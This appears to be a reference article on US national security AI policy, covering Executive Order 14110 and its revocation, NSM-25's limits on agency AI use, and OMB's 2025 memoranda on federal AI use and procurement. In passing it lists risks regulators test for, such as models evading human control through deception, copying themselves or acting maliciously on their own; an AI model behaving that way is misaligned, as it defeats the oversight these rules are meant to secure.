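# United States national security AI policy after the revocation of Executive Order 14110

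## Federal AI directives and the 2023 order that was revoked

United States national security AI policy consists of the presidential directives, agency rules, statutes and contract terms that govern how the federal government builds, buys and uses artificial intelligence for defence and intelligence. It also covers the government's response to security risks from the most capable commercial models, often called frontier models. Presidents have made much of this policy by directive, which a later president can easily withdraw.

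President Joe Biden signed Executive Order (EO) 14110, the central AI directive of his presidency, on 30 October 2023. President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. Three days later he signed EO 14179, which told officials to review everything agencies had done under the old order. The national security memorandum NSM-25, a product of EO 14110, remained in effect until June 2026, when Trump replaced it with his own memorandum, NSPM-11.

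### What EO 14110 required

EO 14110 covered subjects from visas to housing discrimination. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, counted over 100 requirements for federal agencies in it. Most of the security provisions were in its fourth section, and the most demanding one for companies was a reporting requirement.

Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to impose that duty on companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023) defines this as a model that has at least tens of billions of parameters (adjustable numbers), learns from broad data, generally without human labelling, and applies across many contexts. It must also perform well, or be easily modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk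 to security, the economy or public health. The examples are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

Companies had to report on three matters:

- their current and planned training of such models, including the physical and digital security around it;
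- who owned and held the model weights (the trained parameters, which amount to the model itself), and how they protected them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, and what the company had done in response.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, was to write guidance for the red-team tests. Until it did, companies had to report any test results they had on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself.

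A company cannot know before training whether a model will be dangerous, so Biden set an interim reporting threshold that companies could calculate in advance. They had to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. Owners of large computing clusters also had to report each cluster's location and total computing power. A cluster qualified if its machines were in one data centre, had network links of over 100 gigabits per second and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second. Running at exactly that speed, a cluster would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10²⁶ operations, or about five weeks at a third of the speed.

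Commerce could compel these reports because the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of the defence industry. In a proposed rule published in the Federal Register, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned that makers of aircraft, missiles and surveillance equipment were already building AI into their products, so the government needed to know which models existed, how reliable they were and how well their owners guarded them. Asking whether a model could help a terrorist make a pathogen is harder to describe as an industrial survey, but the Bureau said the results would show whether the defence industry needed investment to counter such abilities. The provision is a power to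 collect information, and it gave Commerce no say over whether a company could release a model.

Biden based the order's cloud computing provisions on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and on a national emergency declared in 2015 over cyberattacks. He directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines.

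Two further tasks concerned the government's own use of AI. White House staff had 270 days to draft a national security memorandum for the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and others. The memorandum had to prescribe risk-management practices for national security uses of AI that might affect the rights or safety of people in the United States and, "in appropriate contexts", of people elsewhere. For the rest of government, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memoranda on using AI (M-24-10) and buying it (M-24-18).

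### What agencies had done, and what became of it

Most of the order's deadlines had passed by its first anniversary. The White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) listed more than one hundred actions, all reported as completed on schedule. This was a self-assessment, but GAO's *Agencies Are Implementing Management and Personnel Requirements* (2024) independently supported a small part of it, finding that agencies had fully met all 13 management and hiring requirements it examined.

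The Commerce Department sent a mandatory survey to AI developers on 26 January 2024, two days before its deadline. According to the White House, companies reported red-team results, training plans and computing clusters. The AI Safety Institute, a new body within Commerce, signed agreements with two leading developers to test their models before release. Biden issued the national security memorandum in October 2024.

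In September 2024 the Bureau proposed a permanent reporting system, which would replace its one-off survey with quarterly notices covering the next six months of planned activity. A company that gave notice would have 30 days to answer detailed questions and would have to keep filing until it had nothing to report for seven quarters. The Bureau kept the 10²⁶ threshold for models. For clusters, it raised the network speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the requirement that the machines be in one place. It left biological models to a separate survey. The Bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time. Public comment closed on 11 October 2024, and the Bureau had not issued a final rule when Trump took office.

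Trump revoked EO 14110 through EO 14148. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which reprints EO 14148, lists EO 14110 as one of 78 entries. The revocation ended the president's instruction to collect reports, but it could not repeal the Defense Production Act, so the statutory power to request the same information remained. The cyber emergency behind the cloud provisions also continued, as Trump confirmed in a March 2025 letter to the Speaker of the House.

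The revocation also did not cancel the national security memorandum. Trump gave his National Security Advisor 45 days to review all of Biden's national security memoranda and recommend which to rescind, and they remained in force in the meantime. Biden's EO 14141 on AI infrastructure was not on the list of revoked orders and stayed in force until July 2025.

EO 14179 ordered a review of the actions agencies had taken under EO 14110. Its operative sections, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), required officials to identify actions that conflicted with a new policy of sustaining American "global AI dominance". Agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose doing so, "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law". Where that would take time, they had to grant whatever exemptions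 the existing rules allowed. Actions that did not conflict could stay. Commentators tend to overstate the order, whose opening paragraph does refer to revoking policies. The law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* says it revoked the previous administration's AI policies, and Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, writes that Trump told officials to end every Biden measure regulating advanced models.

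Only OMB's two memoranda came in for revision by name, within 60 days. OMB replaced both in 2025.

### The kinds of instrument

The uneven results follow from differences between the instruments. The table sets out the seven kinds that matter for AI policy.

| Instrument | Who issues it | Whom it binds | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | President | Executive agencies; private parties only where the Constitution or a statute gives the president power over them | A later president revokes it; Congress can override an order that rests on delegated power |
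| National security memorandum | President | The same, in national security matters | A later president replaces or rescinds it |
| OMB memorandum | Director of OMB | Agencies within its scope, outside national security systems | OMB replaces it, often on a president's instruction |
| Agency directive | Head of a department | That department's staff and components | The department reissues or cancels it |
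| Statute | Congress | Anyone within its terms | Congress amends or repeals it, or a court strikes it down |
| Regulation | An agency using power from a statute | Anyone within its terms, companies included | The agency makes a new rule, Congress overrides it or a court sets it aside |
| Contract clause | An agency and a company, by agreement | The company that signs | The parties amend it, or the contract expires or ends early |

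An executive order and a national security memorandum differ mostly in form. The Justice Department's *Legal Effectiveness of a Presidential Directive, as Compared to an Executive Order* (2000) concludes that the two have the same legal effect, because that effect depends on the substance of the president's action rather than the document's title. Both survive a change of administration until a president acts again, unless the document provides otherwise. NSM-25 therefore remained in force even after the president revoked its parent order, Executive Order 14110. In practice, memoranda are harder to track than executive orders, as PBS notes, because presidents do not have to send them to the Federal Register, the government's official gazette.

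Regulations formally take more work to remove than executive orders. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule on exports of advanced AI chips. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) reports that in May 2025 Commerce announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. A company reading only the published regulation would have thought the rule still applied.

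### From the president to a company

Most presidential AI policy reaches companies through what the government buys. The path has five steps.

1. The president issues a directive telling agency heads what to do.
2. OMB or the agency turns the directive into policy for the officials who run programmes and award contracts.
3. A contracting officer, the official with authority to commit the agency's money, puts a clause in the contract. Standard clauses come from the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) and its supplements, which include the Pentagon's DFARS and the General Services Administration's GSAR.
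4. The main contractor writes the same duty into its agreements with suppliers, a practice called flow-down. This matters for AI because the seller is often a cloud provider or systems integrator, with the model's developer one tier below.
5. The agency enforces the clause. It can withhold payment, terminate for default if the company fails to perform, or terminate for convenience if the government no longer wants the contract.

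Presidential memoranda and similar directives typically instruct executive branch officials, and they affect private citizens by changing how those officials apply the law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Directives* (2019). To impose duties on private citizens directly, a president needs power from the Constitution or Congress. Without it, the requirements in an order do not have the force of law, as the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders* explains. The Defense Production Act supplied that power for the reporting duty in EO 14110, so the duty could bind companies that sold nothing to the government. A memorandum telling the Pentagon to demand certain terms from AI vendors creates a duty for the Pentagon, but a vendor owes nothing new until it signs a contract with those terms.

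Adding AI requirements to existing contracts is harder for the government. The FAR's standard terms for commercial products, which cover much ordinary software, require both sides to agree in writing to any change. An agency that wants a new AI clause therefore has to negotiate, wait for renewal or threaten to leave. Under an exception dating from a 1963 Court of Claims decision, *G.L. Christian & Associates v. United States*, courts may read certain clauses into a contract that omitted them if a regulation made them mandatory. Even then, the duty comes from the regulation and not from the president's memorandum.

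AI purchases can also be missed at the third step. GAO (2026) found that some agencies awarded new contracts to obtain AI, while in other cases vendors introduced AI capabilities that the agency had not specifically requested. Officials who set no AI requirement have less reason to add an AI clause. Agencies also bought AI through agreements other than ordinary contracts. The best-known type, the "other transaction", falls outside the FAR, so officials have to negotiate terms that a FAR contract would include as standard.

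The last step has force because the government can terminate contracts, and the Trump administration has relied on this power. According to Klare, NSPM-11 lets the government end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly act against its policy.

### Where the national security rules begin

Which policy enters at the second step depends on the computer system in which the AI runs. The dividing line is the term "national security system". EO 14110 took its meaning from a statute, 44 U.S.C. 3552(b)(6), which covers information systems that an agency uses or operates, and those that a contractor runs on its behalf. A system qualifies if its function, operation or use

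- involves intelligence activities;
- involves code-making or code-breaking related to national security;
- involves the command and control of military forces;
- involves equipment that is an integral part of a weapon; or
- is critical to the direct fulfilment of military or intelligence missions.

A system also qualifies if procedures for classified information protect it at all times. Congress excluded routine administration, such as payroll, finance, logistics and personnel management, from the "critical to missions" category.

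A single agency can therefore have both civilian and national security systems. A payroll program at the Pentagon is normally civilian, while a classified network at the Department of Energy is a national security system. A classified system that a company runs for an agency is also a national security system, even though the company owns the hardware.

In EO 14110, Biden repeatedly distinguished national security systems from other government systems. NIST's red-team guidelines excluded AI used as a component of a national security system. Biden also ordered trials of AI for finding flaws in government software, which the Pentagon ran for national security systems and the Department of Homeland Security ran for other systems. The planned memorandum was slightly broader than the statutory definition, since it was to cover AI in national security systems "or for military and intelligence purposes".

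OMB's published memoranda set the rules for AI in civilian systems. National security systems fall under the president's national security memoranda and binding security requirements from the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body. The director of the National Security Agency is the technical authority for these systems, with the title of National Manager. A developer that sells one model for both kinds of system can therefore face two sets of testing and security terms.

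## The 2024 national security memorandum (NSM-25) and its limits on AI use

President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) on 24 October 2024, twelve days before the election that returned Donald Trump to office. EO 14110 had called for the memorandum, which is nearly 40 pages long, according to *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* by the think tank CSIS. In *The National Security Memo on AI*, Shaw (2025) counts more than 80 tasks that it requires agencies to complete.

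The detailed limits on AI use were in a companion document to NSM-25, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). This made the rules easier to change, because a committee of deputies at the National Security Council could update the framework without a new presidential memorandum.

### Aims and assignments

The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) aimed for the United States to lead the world in developing safe, secure and trustworthy AI, to use powerful AI for national security with safeguards, and to keep building international rules for AI with allies and partners. In *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (2024), Biden's National Security Advisor pointed out that public money had driven nuclear physics, space exploration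 and the internet, whereas private companies were driving AI. Many of the memorandum's assignments therefore concerned testing, protecting and buying a technology that the government did not make.

The memorandum made the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute the main point of contact for AI developers and put it in charge of unclassified tests of frontier models. The institute had 180 days to seek tests of at least two unreleased models. It was to examine whether they could assist cyberattacks, speed up work on chemical or biological weapons, act maliciously on their own, or automate the development of other models with such abilities. If officials found that a model could significantly harm public safety, the institute would pass the finding and any recommendations to the developer. As Shaw notes, these provisions placed no duties on companies, unlike the reporting rule in EO 14110.

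Other agencies handled the tests that needed classified information. The National Security Agency (NSA) had to develop fast classified tests of how much a model could speed up offensive cyber operations. The Energy Department, which oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories, had to do the same for nuclear and radiological risks and complete an initial evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model. The department was to test models as supplied and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning (further training) or other changes that might make them more capable. For chemical and biological threats, the memorandum called for a roadmap and a pilot project.

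The memorandum's published text ordered a review of intelligence priorities, with recommendations to follow, though Sullivan said the memorandum made foreign threats to the American AI sector a top-tier intelligence priority. It also required intelligence officials to list the points in the AI supply chain that foreign actors could most plausibly disrupt. The committee that screens foreign investment had to consider whether a deal would expose training techniques or other valuable secrets.

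The memorandum required agencies to consider frontier AI when planning new computing facilities, and the National Science Foundation was to share computing power with universities and others who lacked it. White House staff were to speed up permits for data centres and the clean energy to run them. The State, Defense and Homeland Security departments were to use all available legal powers to bring foreign AI experts into the country quickly.

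For companies that sold to the government, the memorandum's most relevant assignment concerned purchasing. A working group led by the Pentagon and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) had to recommend changes to the purchasing rules, including objective measures of safety and simpler procedures for firms without experienced contracting teams. The council responsible for the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) then had to "consider" proposing amendments, but was not ordered to adopt them.

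Counting from 24 October 2024, the main deadlines fell as follows.

| Task | Who | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Appoint chief AI officers and set up governance boards | Each covered agency | 23 December 2024 |
| Review intelligence priorities | National Security Council staff and ODNI | 22 January 2025 |
| Develop classified cyber testing | NSA | 21 February 2025 |
| Develop nuclear and radiological testing | Energy Department | 21 February 2025 |
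| Issue minimum cybersecurity guidance for AI in national security systems | National Manager | 23 March 2025 |
| Seek tests of two unreleased models | AI Safety Institute | 22 April 2025 |
| Begin minimum practices for high-impact AI | Each covered agency | 22 April 2025 |
| Recommend purchasing changes | Pentagon and ODNI working group | 22 May 2025 |
| Submit first progress reports to the president | Seven departments and agencies | 21 July 2025 |

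Trump took office 88 days after Biden issued the memorandum. Biden's officials had time to appoint people and form committees, but most of the substantive work came due under Trump, who had promised to revoke Executive Order 14110, which had called for the memorandum.

### What agencies could not do

The framework applied to new and existing AI that an agency used as part of a national security system, whether the agency had built or bought it. It did not cover basic research or the evaluation of a vendor's product solely to decide whether to buy it.

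Agencies could not use AI with the intent or purpose to:

- profile, target or track people solely because they had exercised legal rights such as free speech or assembly;
- unlawfully burden free speech or access to a lawyer;
- unlawfully disadvantage people because of traits such as race, sex, religion or disability;
- detect a person's emotions without a lawful and justified reason, such as supporting the health of consenting staff;
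- infer traits such as religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation or political identity from biometric data alone;
- estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and trained human oversight;
- make the final decision on someone's immigration status or entry to the country;
- circulate intelligence based solely on AI output without warning readers of that fact;
- remove the human "in the loop" from actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

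Only some of these were outright bans. The items on free speech and discrimination covered conduct that was already unlawful, while the items on casualty estimates and intelligence reports set conditions for using AI. The nuclear rule was stricter. *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (Liang, 2024) describes it as restating the administration's existing position. The rule covered actions critical to "informing" the president as well as to carrying out an order, so as written it extended to the analysis of warning data before any launch decision. An agency could still use AI for that analysis if a person remained in the process.

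### High-impact uses and minimum practices

A permitted use of AI counted as "high-impact" if the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision that could create or worsen significant risks to national security, international norms, democratic values, rights, privacy or safety. Agencies had to check every existing and planned use against this definition.

The framework also required agencies to presume that AI was high-impact if it controlled or "significantly influenced" the outcome of certain activities. These included tracking people in real time by biometrics alone, classifying someone as a terrorist or insider threat, and determining immigration status. Others were managing biological or nuclear materials that could unintentionally become weapons, and deploying malicious software that let AI rewrite code without human oversight. The list also included activities from OMB's civilian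 memorandum M-24-10 when they occurred in the United States, affected US persons or concerned immigration. A separate Pentagon directive covered AI in autonomous weapons.

For every high-impact use, an agency had to meet a set of minimum practices:

1. Assess the benefits and risks, and show that AI suited the task better than the alternatives. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks, the agency should not use the AI.
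2. Check the origin, quality and relevance of the data.
3. Test the system in realistic conditions and, where practicable, have someone outside its development evaluate it.
4. Look for unlawful discrimination and harmful bias, including differences in accuracy between demographic groups, and reduce them.
5. Train operators, guard against excessive trust in the machine, and make clear which people were accountable for decisions.
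6. Monitor the system in use, review it periodically, and give staff a way to report misuse.

The data requirement affected companies more directly than any other part of the framework. An agency that could not inspect a vendor's training data had to obtain a sufficient description of it from the AI or data provider. The requirement applied to the agency, but a vendor that refused to help could make its own product harder for the agency to use.

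Each agency's chief AI officer oversaw compliance and normally chaired a board of senior officials from fields such as law, budget, security and privacy. Every year the agency had to send the National Security Advisor an inventory of its high-impact AI uses that described their purposes, benefits and risks. It also had to update its whistleblower protections and train both the people who built, operated and supervised AI and the privacy officers who reviewed it.

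A chief AI officer could waive any of the minimum practices for a particular system, after consulting civil liberties and privacy officers or other relevant officials. The officer had to determine in writing that following the practice would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, unacceptably impede critical operations, or cause exceptionally grave damage to national security. A waiver lasted up to a year and was renewable. The officer could not delegate the decision and had to report it to the department head and the National Security Advisor within three days. The Pentagon and ODNI had to publish the total number of waivers each year. Officers could not use waivers to permit the prohibited uses.

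### An example: flagging suspected terrorists

Suppose an intelligence agency buys a tool that searches travel records and intercepted messages and gives analysts the names of possible terrorists for a watchlist. The tool supports intelligence activities, so the framework applies.

The agency checks the prohibitions first. If the tool flags people solely for attending protests, the agency cannot use it for that purpose. If protest attendance is one of five factors, the tool probably falls outside the ban, because the ban uses the word "solely". The tool is also presumed to be high-impact because it influences whether officials treat someone as a suspected terrorist, even though an analyst makes the final judgement.

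The agency then has to assess false alarms. A tool might screen a million travellers, of whom 100 are real threats, and catch 90 per cent of the threats while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of everyone else. It would produce 90 correct flags and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. In a laboratory test with equal numbers of threats and innocent people, about 99 flags in a hundred would be correct. An agency that relied on the laboratory result would greatly overestimate how often the tool's flags are correct, which is why the requirement for realistic testing matters. The agency also has to compare error rates between groups and train its analysts to treat a flag as a lead to investigate.

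The tool goes into the annual inventory. If the chief AI officer decides that comparing groups would unacceptably delay a critical operation, the officer can waive that practice. The published total rises by one. The framework gives the flagged travellers no right to know. Federal employees had more protection. If similar software flagged an employee as an insider threat and the agency withdrew the employee's access to classified information, the agency had to disclose the use of AI, as far as the law allowed, and offer human review where practicable.

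### Criticism and defence

Civil society groups had complained of secrecy before Biden signed the memorandum. In a July 2024 letter published by the Brennan Center (2024), they praised OMB's civilian rules but wrote that little was known about the AI that agencies were deploying.

The finished documents drew criticism in responses collected by Just Security, an online law and policy journal. Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union argued that agencies would continue "policing themselves" and that people harmed by AI would receive neither notice nor redress. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official, compared the waiver process to agencies grading their own homework. Toomey and Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center both objected to the word "solely" in the ban on targeting people for exercising their rights, because an agency can usually point to another reason. Patel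 added that the public could not tell which programmes came under the framework and which under OMB's rules.

Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former White House lawyer, noted that the memorandum required reports to the president and the National Security Advisor but none to Congress. The framework partly met her objection by requiring civil liberties officers to describe waivers in the annual reports they send to Congress under a 2007 statute. Patel doubted that this would reveal much, since earlier reports had often been sanitised and short on detail. The published waiver totals were also hard to interpret, since ten waivers would be alarming among twenty high-impact uses but unremarkable among two thousand, and the framework did not require agencies to publish their inventories of those uses.

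Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, worried instead that the limits could rule out valuable uses. He argued that officials should keep reviewing the categories because China would not observe American limits.

The administration argued that clear rules would speed up adoption. Sullivan compared the framework to early railway safety standards, which he said had allowed trains to run faster. In the White House's *Background Press Call* (2024), an official said agencies experimented less when they did not know what law and policy allowed. The argument is plausible for a flat rule, such as the ban on letting AI make final immigration decisions, but less convincing for terms such as "principal basis" and "significantly influenced", which a cautious official would still ask a lawyer to interpret. Neither Sullivan nor the official offered adoption figures to support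 the claim.

### From January 2025 to June 2026

Trump rescinded NSM-25 on 5 June 2026, more than sixteen months after he revoked EO 14110. Shaw wrote in January 2025 that Trump might rescind the whole memorandum, repeal only some provisions, or informally tell agency heads to stop carrying out parts of it. He expected Trump to drop the provisions on bias first and thought he might keep the testing provisions because they were voluntary for companies.

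The memorandum was still in place in spring 2025, as the Just Security podcast episode *Trump's AI Strategy Takes Shape* noted. Its successor, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), rescinded "National Security Memorandum-25 and associated guidance". This wording would have been unnecessary if Trump had already withdrawn the earlier memorandum.

The framework's list of high-impact activities drew on an appendix to M-24-10, so what the list covered became uncertain when OMB replaced M-24-10 in 2025. The list named only the original appendix, although the framework elsewhere referred to M-24-10 "and its successor policies". Agencies could read this as preserving the 2024 activities or as leaving a gap. Shaw had predicted that repealing M-24-10 would in effect remove those activities.

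The memorandum's legal standing is much clearer than its use. Agencies were to publish their own guidance where feasible, along with the waiver totals, but their inventories and progress reports went to the White House, so much of the evidence of whether they complied was never meant to be public. Informal instructions of the sort Shaw described would also have left few public records.

In explaining why the Trump administration replaced NSM-25, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) calls the memorandum outdated and blames it for "ideological mandates" and dangerous dependence on single vendors. The charge about vendors fits the text poorly. The full version, available in the AGORA database of AI policy documents as *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), told the purchasing group to seek "a wide range of AI systems" and a competitive market.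 The group's recommendations were due four months into Trump's own term.

The rescission also ended the framework. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that NSPM-11 contains no comparable list of prohibited uses and minimum practices. Conduct that was already unlawful remained so, but the ban on inferring a person's religion from biometrics alone had done more than restate existing law, and it stopped applying as a White House rule.

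## The 2025 budget office rules for civilian agencies

After NSM-25 ended, OMB's rules for civilian systems were the most detailed White House rules on the government's use of AI. They also matter for national security, because NSPM-11 directs the officials drafting new national security rules to keep them as consistent as appropriate with M-25-21, one of OMB's memoranda.

On 3 April 2025, OMB issued M-25-21, on using AI, and M-25-22, on buying it, to replace M-24-10 and M-24-18. Friedler (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, calls such documents "intermediate instruments", which turn broad principles into procedures officials can follow. The think tank Brookings, in *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*, sees the new pair as largely continuing earlier policy. Agencies did keep their chief AI officers, governance boards, public inventories and minimum safeguards,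 but OMB made larger cuts to their obligations to individuals and to what they had to require of vendors.

### Which uses need safeguards

M-24-10 had separate categories for "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI. In M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), OMB combined them into "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on:

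- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy;
- access to education, housing, credit, employment and similar programmes;
- access to critical government resources or services;
- human health and safety;
- critical infrastructure or public safety; or
- strategic assets, including information marked as sensitive or classified.

OMB presumes that 15 kinds of use are high-impact, including medical diagnosis, identifying criminal suspects, immigration risk assessments, benefits decisions and federal hiring. The earlier memorandum, Young's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), had 28 entries in its two lists. FedScoop, a news site on government technology, noted that the new list omits election integrity and the copying of a person's voice or likeness without consent. The new list also omits emotion detection, tenant screening and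 recommendations on child custody. Any of these uses can still be high-impact if it meets the general definition, but agencies no longer have to presume that it is.

The presumption also became harder to trigger. In 2024 it applied to AI that would "control or significantly influence" an outcome on the list. It now applies only if the output is a principal basis for the decision. If software ranks benefit claims by fraud risk for a caseworker who also reads the file, the ranking probably influences the outcome significantly, but the agency could argue that the file is the principal basis. Having a person make the final decision does not by itself exempt the software, because OMB states that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight.

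Under M-24-10, only the chief AI officer could decide, based on a documented risk assessment, that a listed use was not high-impact. Under the 2025 rules, any "appropriate agency official" can do so by notifying the chief AI officer in writing, who can overrule the decision.

M-25-21 does not cover AI used as a component of a national security system. A footnote refers agencies instead to the Pentagon's responsible AI strategy, the intelligence community's ethics principles and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. The footnote does not mention NSM-25's framework, which was still in force. Intelligence agencies are exempt from the minimum practices even for their civilian systems, although OMB encourages them to comply. The practices do apply to the Pentagon's civilian systems, but the Pentagon does not have to list its individual AI uses in an inventory.

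M-25-21 has no list of prohibited uses. National security rules modelled on it would therefore not bring back the bans in NSM-25's framework unless the drafters added them.

### The minimum practices

M-24-10 set nine practices for all rights-impacting or safety-impacting AI and six more for rights-impacting AI alone. M-25-21 sets seven for every high-impact use. Much of the reduction comes from merging earlier practices.

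| Practice in M-25-21 | Counterpart in M-24-10 | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Test before deployment and plan how to reduce risks | Testing in a real-world context | Kept |
| Complete an impact assessment, including an independent review within the agency | Impact assessment; independent evaluation | Merged. A named official must now sign to accept the risk, and the assessment must cover costs |
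| Monitor performance and harmful effects | Monitoring; regular risk reviews; reducing new risks; monitoring for discrimination | Four practices merged. Human review is "periodic" rather than at least yearly |
| Train and assess operators | The same | Kept |
| Provide suitable human oversight and, when practicable, a fail-safe | The same | Kept in less detail |
| Offer timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate | Human consideration and remedy, for rights-impacting AI only | Extended to all high-impact AI |
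| Give users and the public a way to submit feedback, where appropriate | Consultation with affected communities, for rights-impacting AI only | Weakened from a duty to consult |

Four of the 2024 practices have no direct replacement. Agencies no longer have to give plain-language notice to people who use an AI-based service, notify individuals of an adverse decision made with AI, offer a human alternative on request, or test whether a system performs worse for some demographic groups. Parts of the last requirement survive in the impact assessment, which must describe any data on legally protected groups and any plans to reduce unlawful discrimination. OMB also no longer instructs agencies to use AI only if its benefits meaningfully outweigh its risks, but they must still stop using high-impact AI if they cannot properly reduce the risks.

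The loss of individual notice weakens the right of appeal. If an agency denied someone a benefit because software had flagged the claim as fraudulent, M-24-10 required the agency to tell that person about the AI and, where applicable, the right to appeal. M-25-21 keeps the right to appeal but drops the duty to disclose the AI, so a claimant may challenge the decision without knowing that the software could be wrong.

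### Deadlines, waivers and pilots

The table below lists the main deadlines in M-25-21, counted from 3 April 2025. The deadlines for strategies and governance boards apply only to the large agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act.

| Task | Due |
|---|---|
| Name a chief AI officer | 2 June 2025 |
| Convene an AI governance board | 2 July 2025 |
| Publish an AI strategy | 30 September 2025 |
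| Publish a compliance plan, or state that the agency does not use or expect to use covered AI | 30 September 2025 |
| Update internal policies and adopt one on generative AI | 29 December 2025 |
| Document the minimum practices for high-impact AI, or stop using it | 3 April 2026 |
| Publish summaries of waivers and of decisions that a listed use is not high-impact | 3 April 2026 |
| Publish an inventory of AI uses | Every year |

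The test for a waiver is the same as in 2024. A chief AI officer can waive a practice for a specific system after determining in writing that following it would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer cannot delegate the decision, must report it to OMB within 30 days and must certify each year that the waiver is still valid. Agencies must publish a summary of each waiver and its justification, or state that they have none. Under NSM-25's framework, only the Pentagon and ODNI had to publish information about waivers, and they only had to give totals.

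OMB also added an exemption for pilot programmes. The chief AI officer must certify the pilot, people must be able to opt in or out when possible, and the agency must apply the minimum practices where practicable. A pilot has to be "of limited scale and duration", but OMB set no maximum for either. An agency could use the exemption to find faults before a full launch, but it could also keep renewing the pilot.

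### Buying AI

M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), excludes intelligence agencies and AI bought as a component of a national security system. It also excludes common commercial products with embedded AI, such as a word processor that suggests text. It applies to contracts from solicitations (invitations to bid) issued on or after 30 September 2025, and to older contracts when an agency exercises an option to renew or extend them after that date.

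A long contract with no option to exercise can therefore remain outside M-25-22 for years. The minimum practices in M-25-21 still apply to the agency's use of the product, so the agency may need documents from a vendor that never agreed to supply them. To prevent this, M-24-18, *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Young, 2024), had required agencies to bring existing contracts for rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI into compliance by 1 December 2024. Its rules for other AI contracts took effect on 23 March 2025, eleven days before OMB rescinded them.

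Each agency must adopt a process for handling data ownership and intellectual property and write matching terms into its contracts. The terms should permanently bar vendors from using non-public agency inputs, and the resulting outputs, to train publicly or commercially available AI unless the agency explicitly consents. Vendors should collect and keep agency data only when the contract reasonably requires it.

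Contracts must include protections against lock-in, where changing vendor becomes too costly. These include portable data and models, rights to code produced under the contract, training for agency staff, and transparent licences and prices. An agency that decides not to extend a contract should start arranging the transfer of its data immediately.

M-25-22 also states a policy to "buy American" and to maximise the use of AI developed and produced in the United States, consistent with applicable law. It does not define American AI or give it a price advantage. It gives a contracting officer no test for choosing between, for example, an American product built on a foreign open-weight model and a foreign product running in an American data centre.

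OMB shortened or dropped many of the terms in M-24-18.

| Subject | M-24-18 | M-25-22 |
|---|---|---|
| Training on agency data | Ban without consent, listed as a best practice | Kept, as part of each agency's required process |
| Lock-in | Portability, knowledge transfer, clear pricing and no fees for removing data | Kept, without the term on removal fees |
| Serious AI incidents | Vendors to report within 72 hours, or as severity requires | No equivalent |
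| New AI features | Agencies should require advance notice | Agencies should consider requiring it |
| General-purpose generative AI | Labels on realistic synthetic media, red-team results and filters against illegal content | No specific terms; OMB promised a "playbook" |
| Biometric identification | Accuracy evidence across groups, usage logs and NIST testing where practicable | No specific terms; OMB promised a "playbook" |
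| Environmental effects | Agencies should consider energy and water use | No equivalent |

The incident reporting term, now dropped, was one of the more useful for security. OMB's examples of incidents included loss of life, damage to property and the failure of an agency's mission, which existing data breach rules would not necessarily cover. Agencies can still negotiate the same term, but M-25-22 does not prompt them to.

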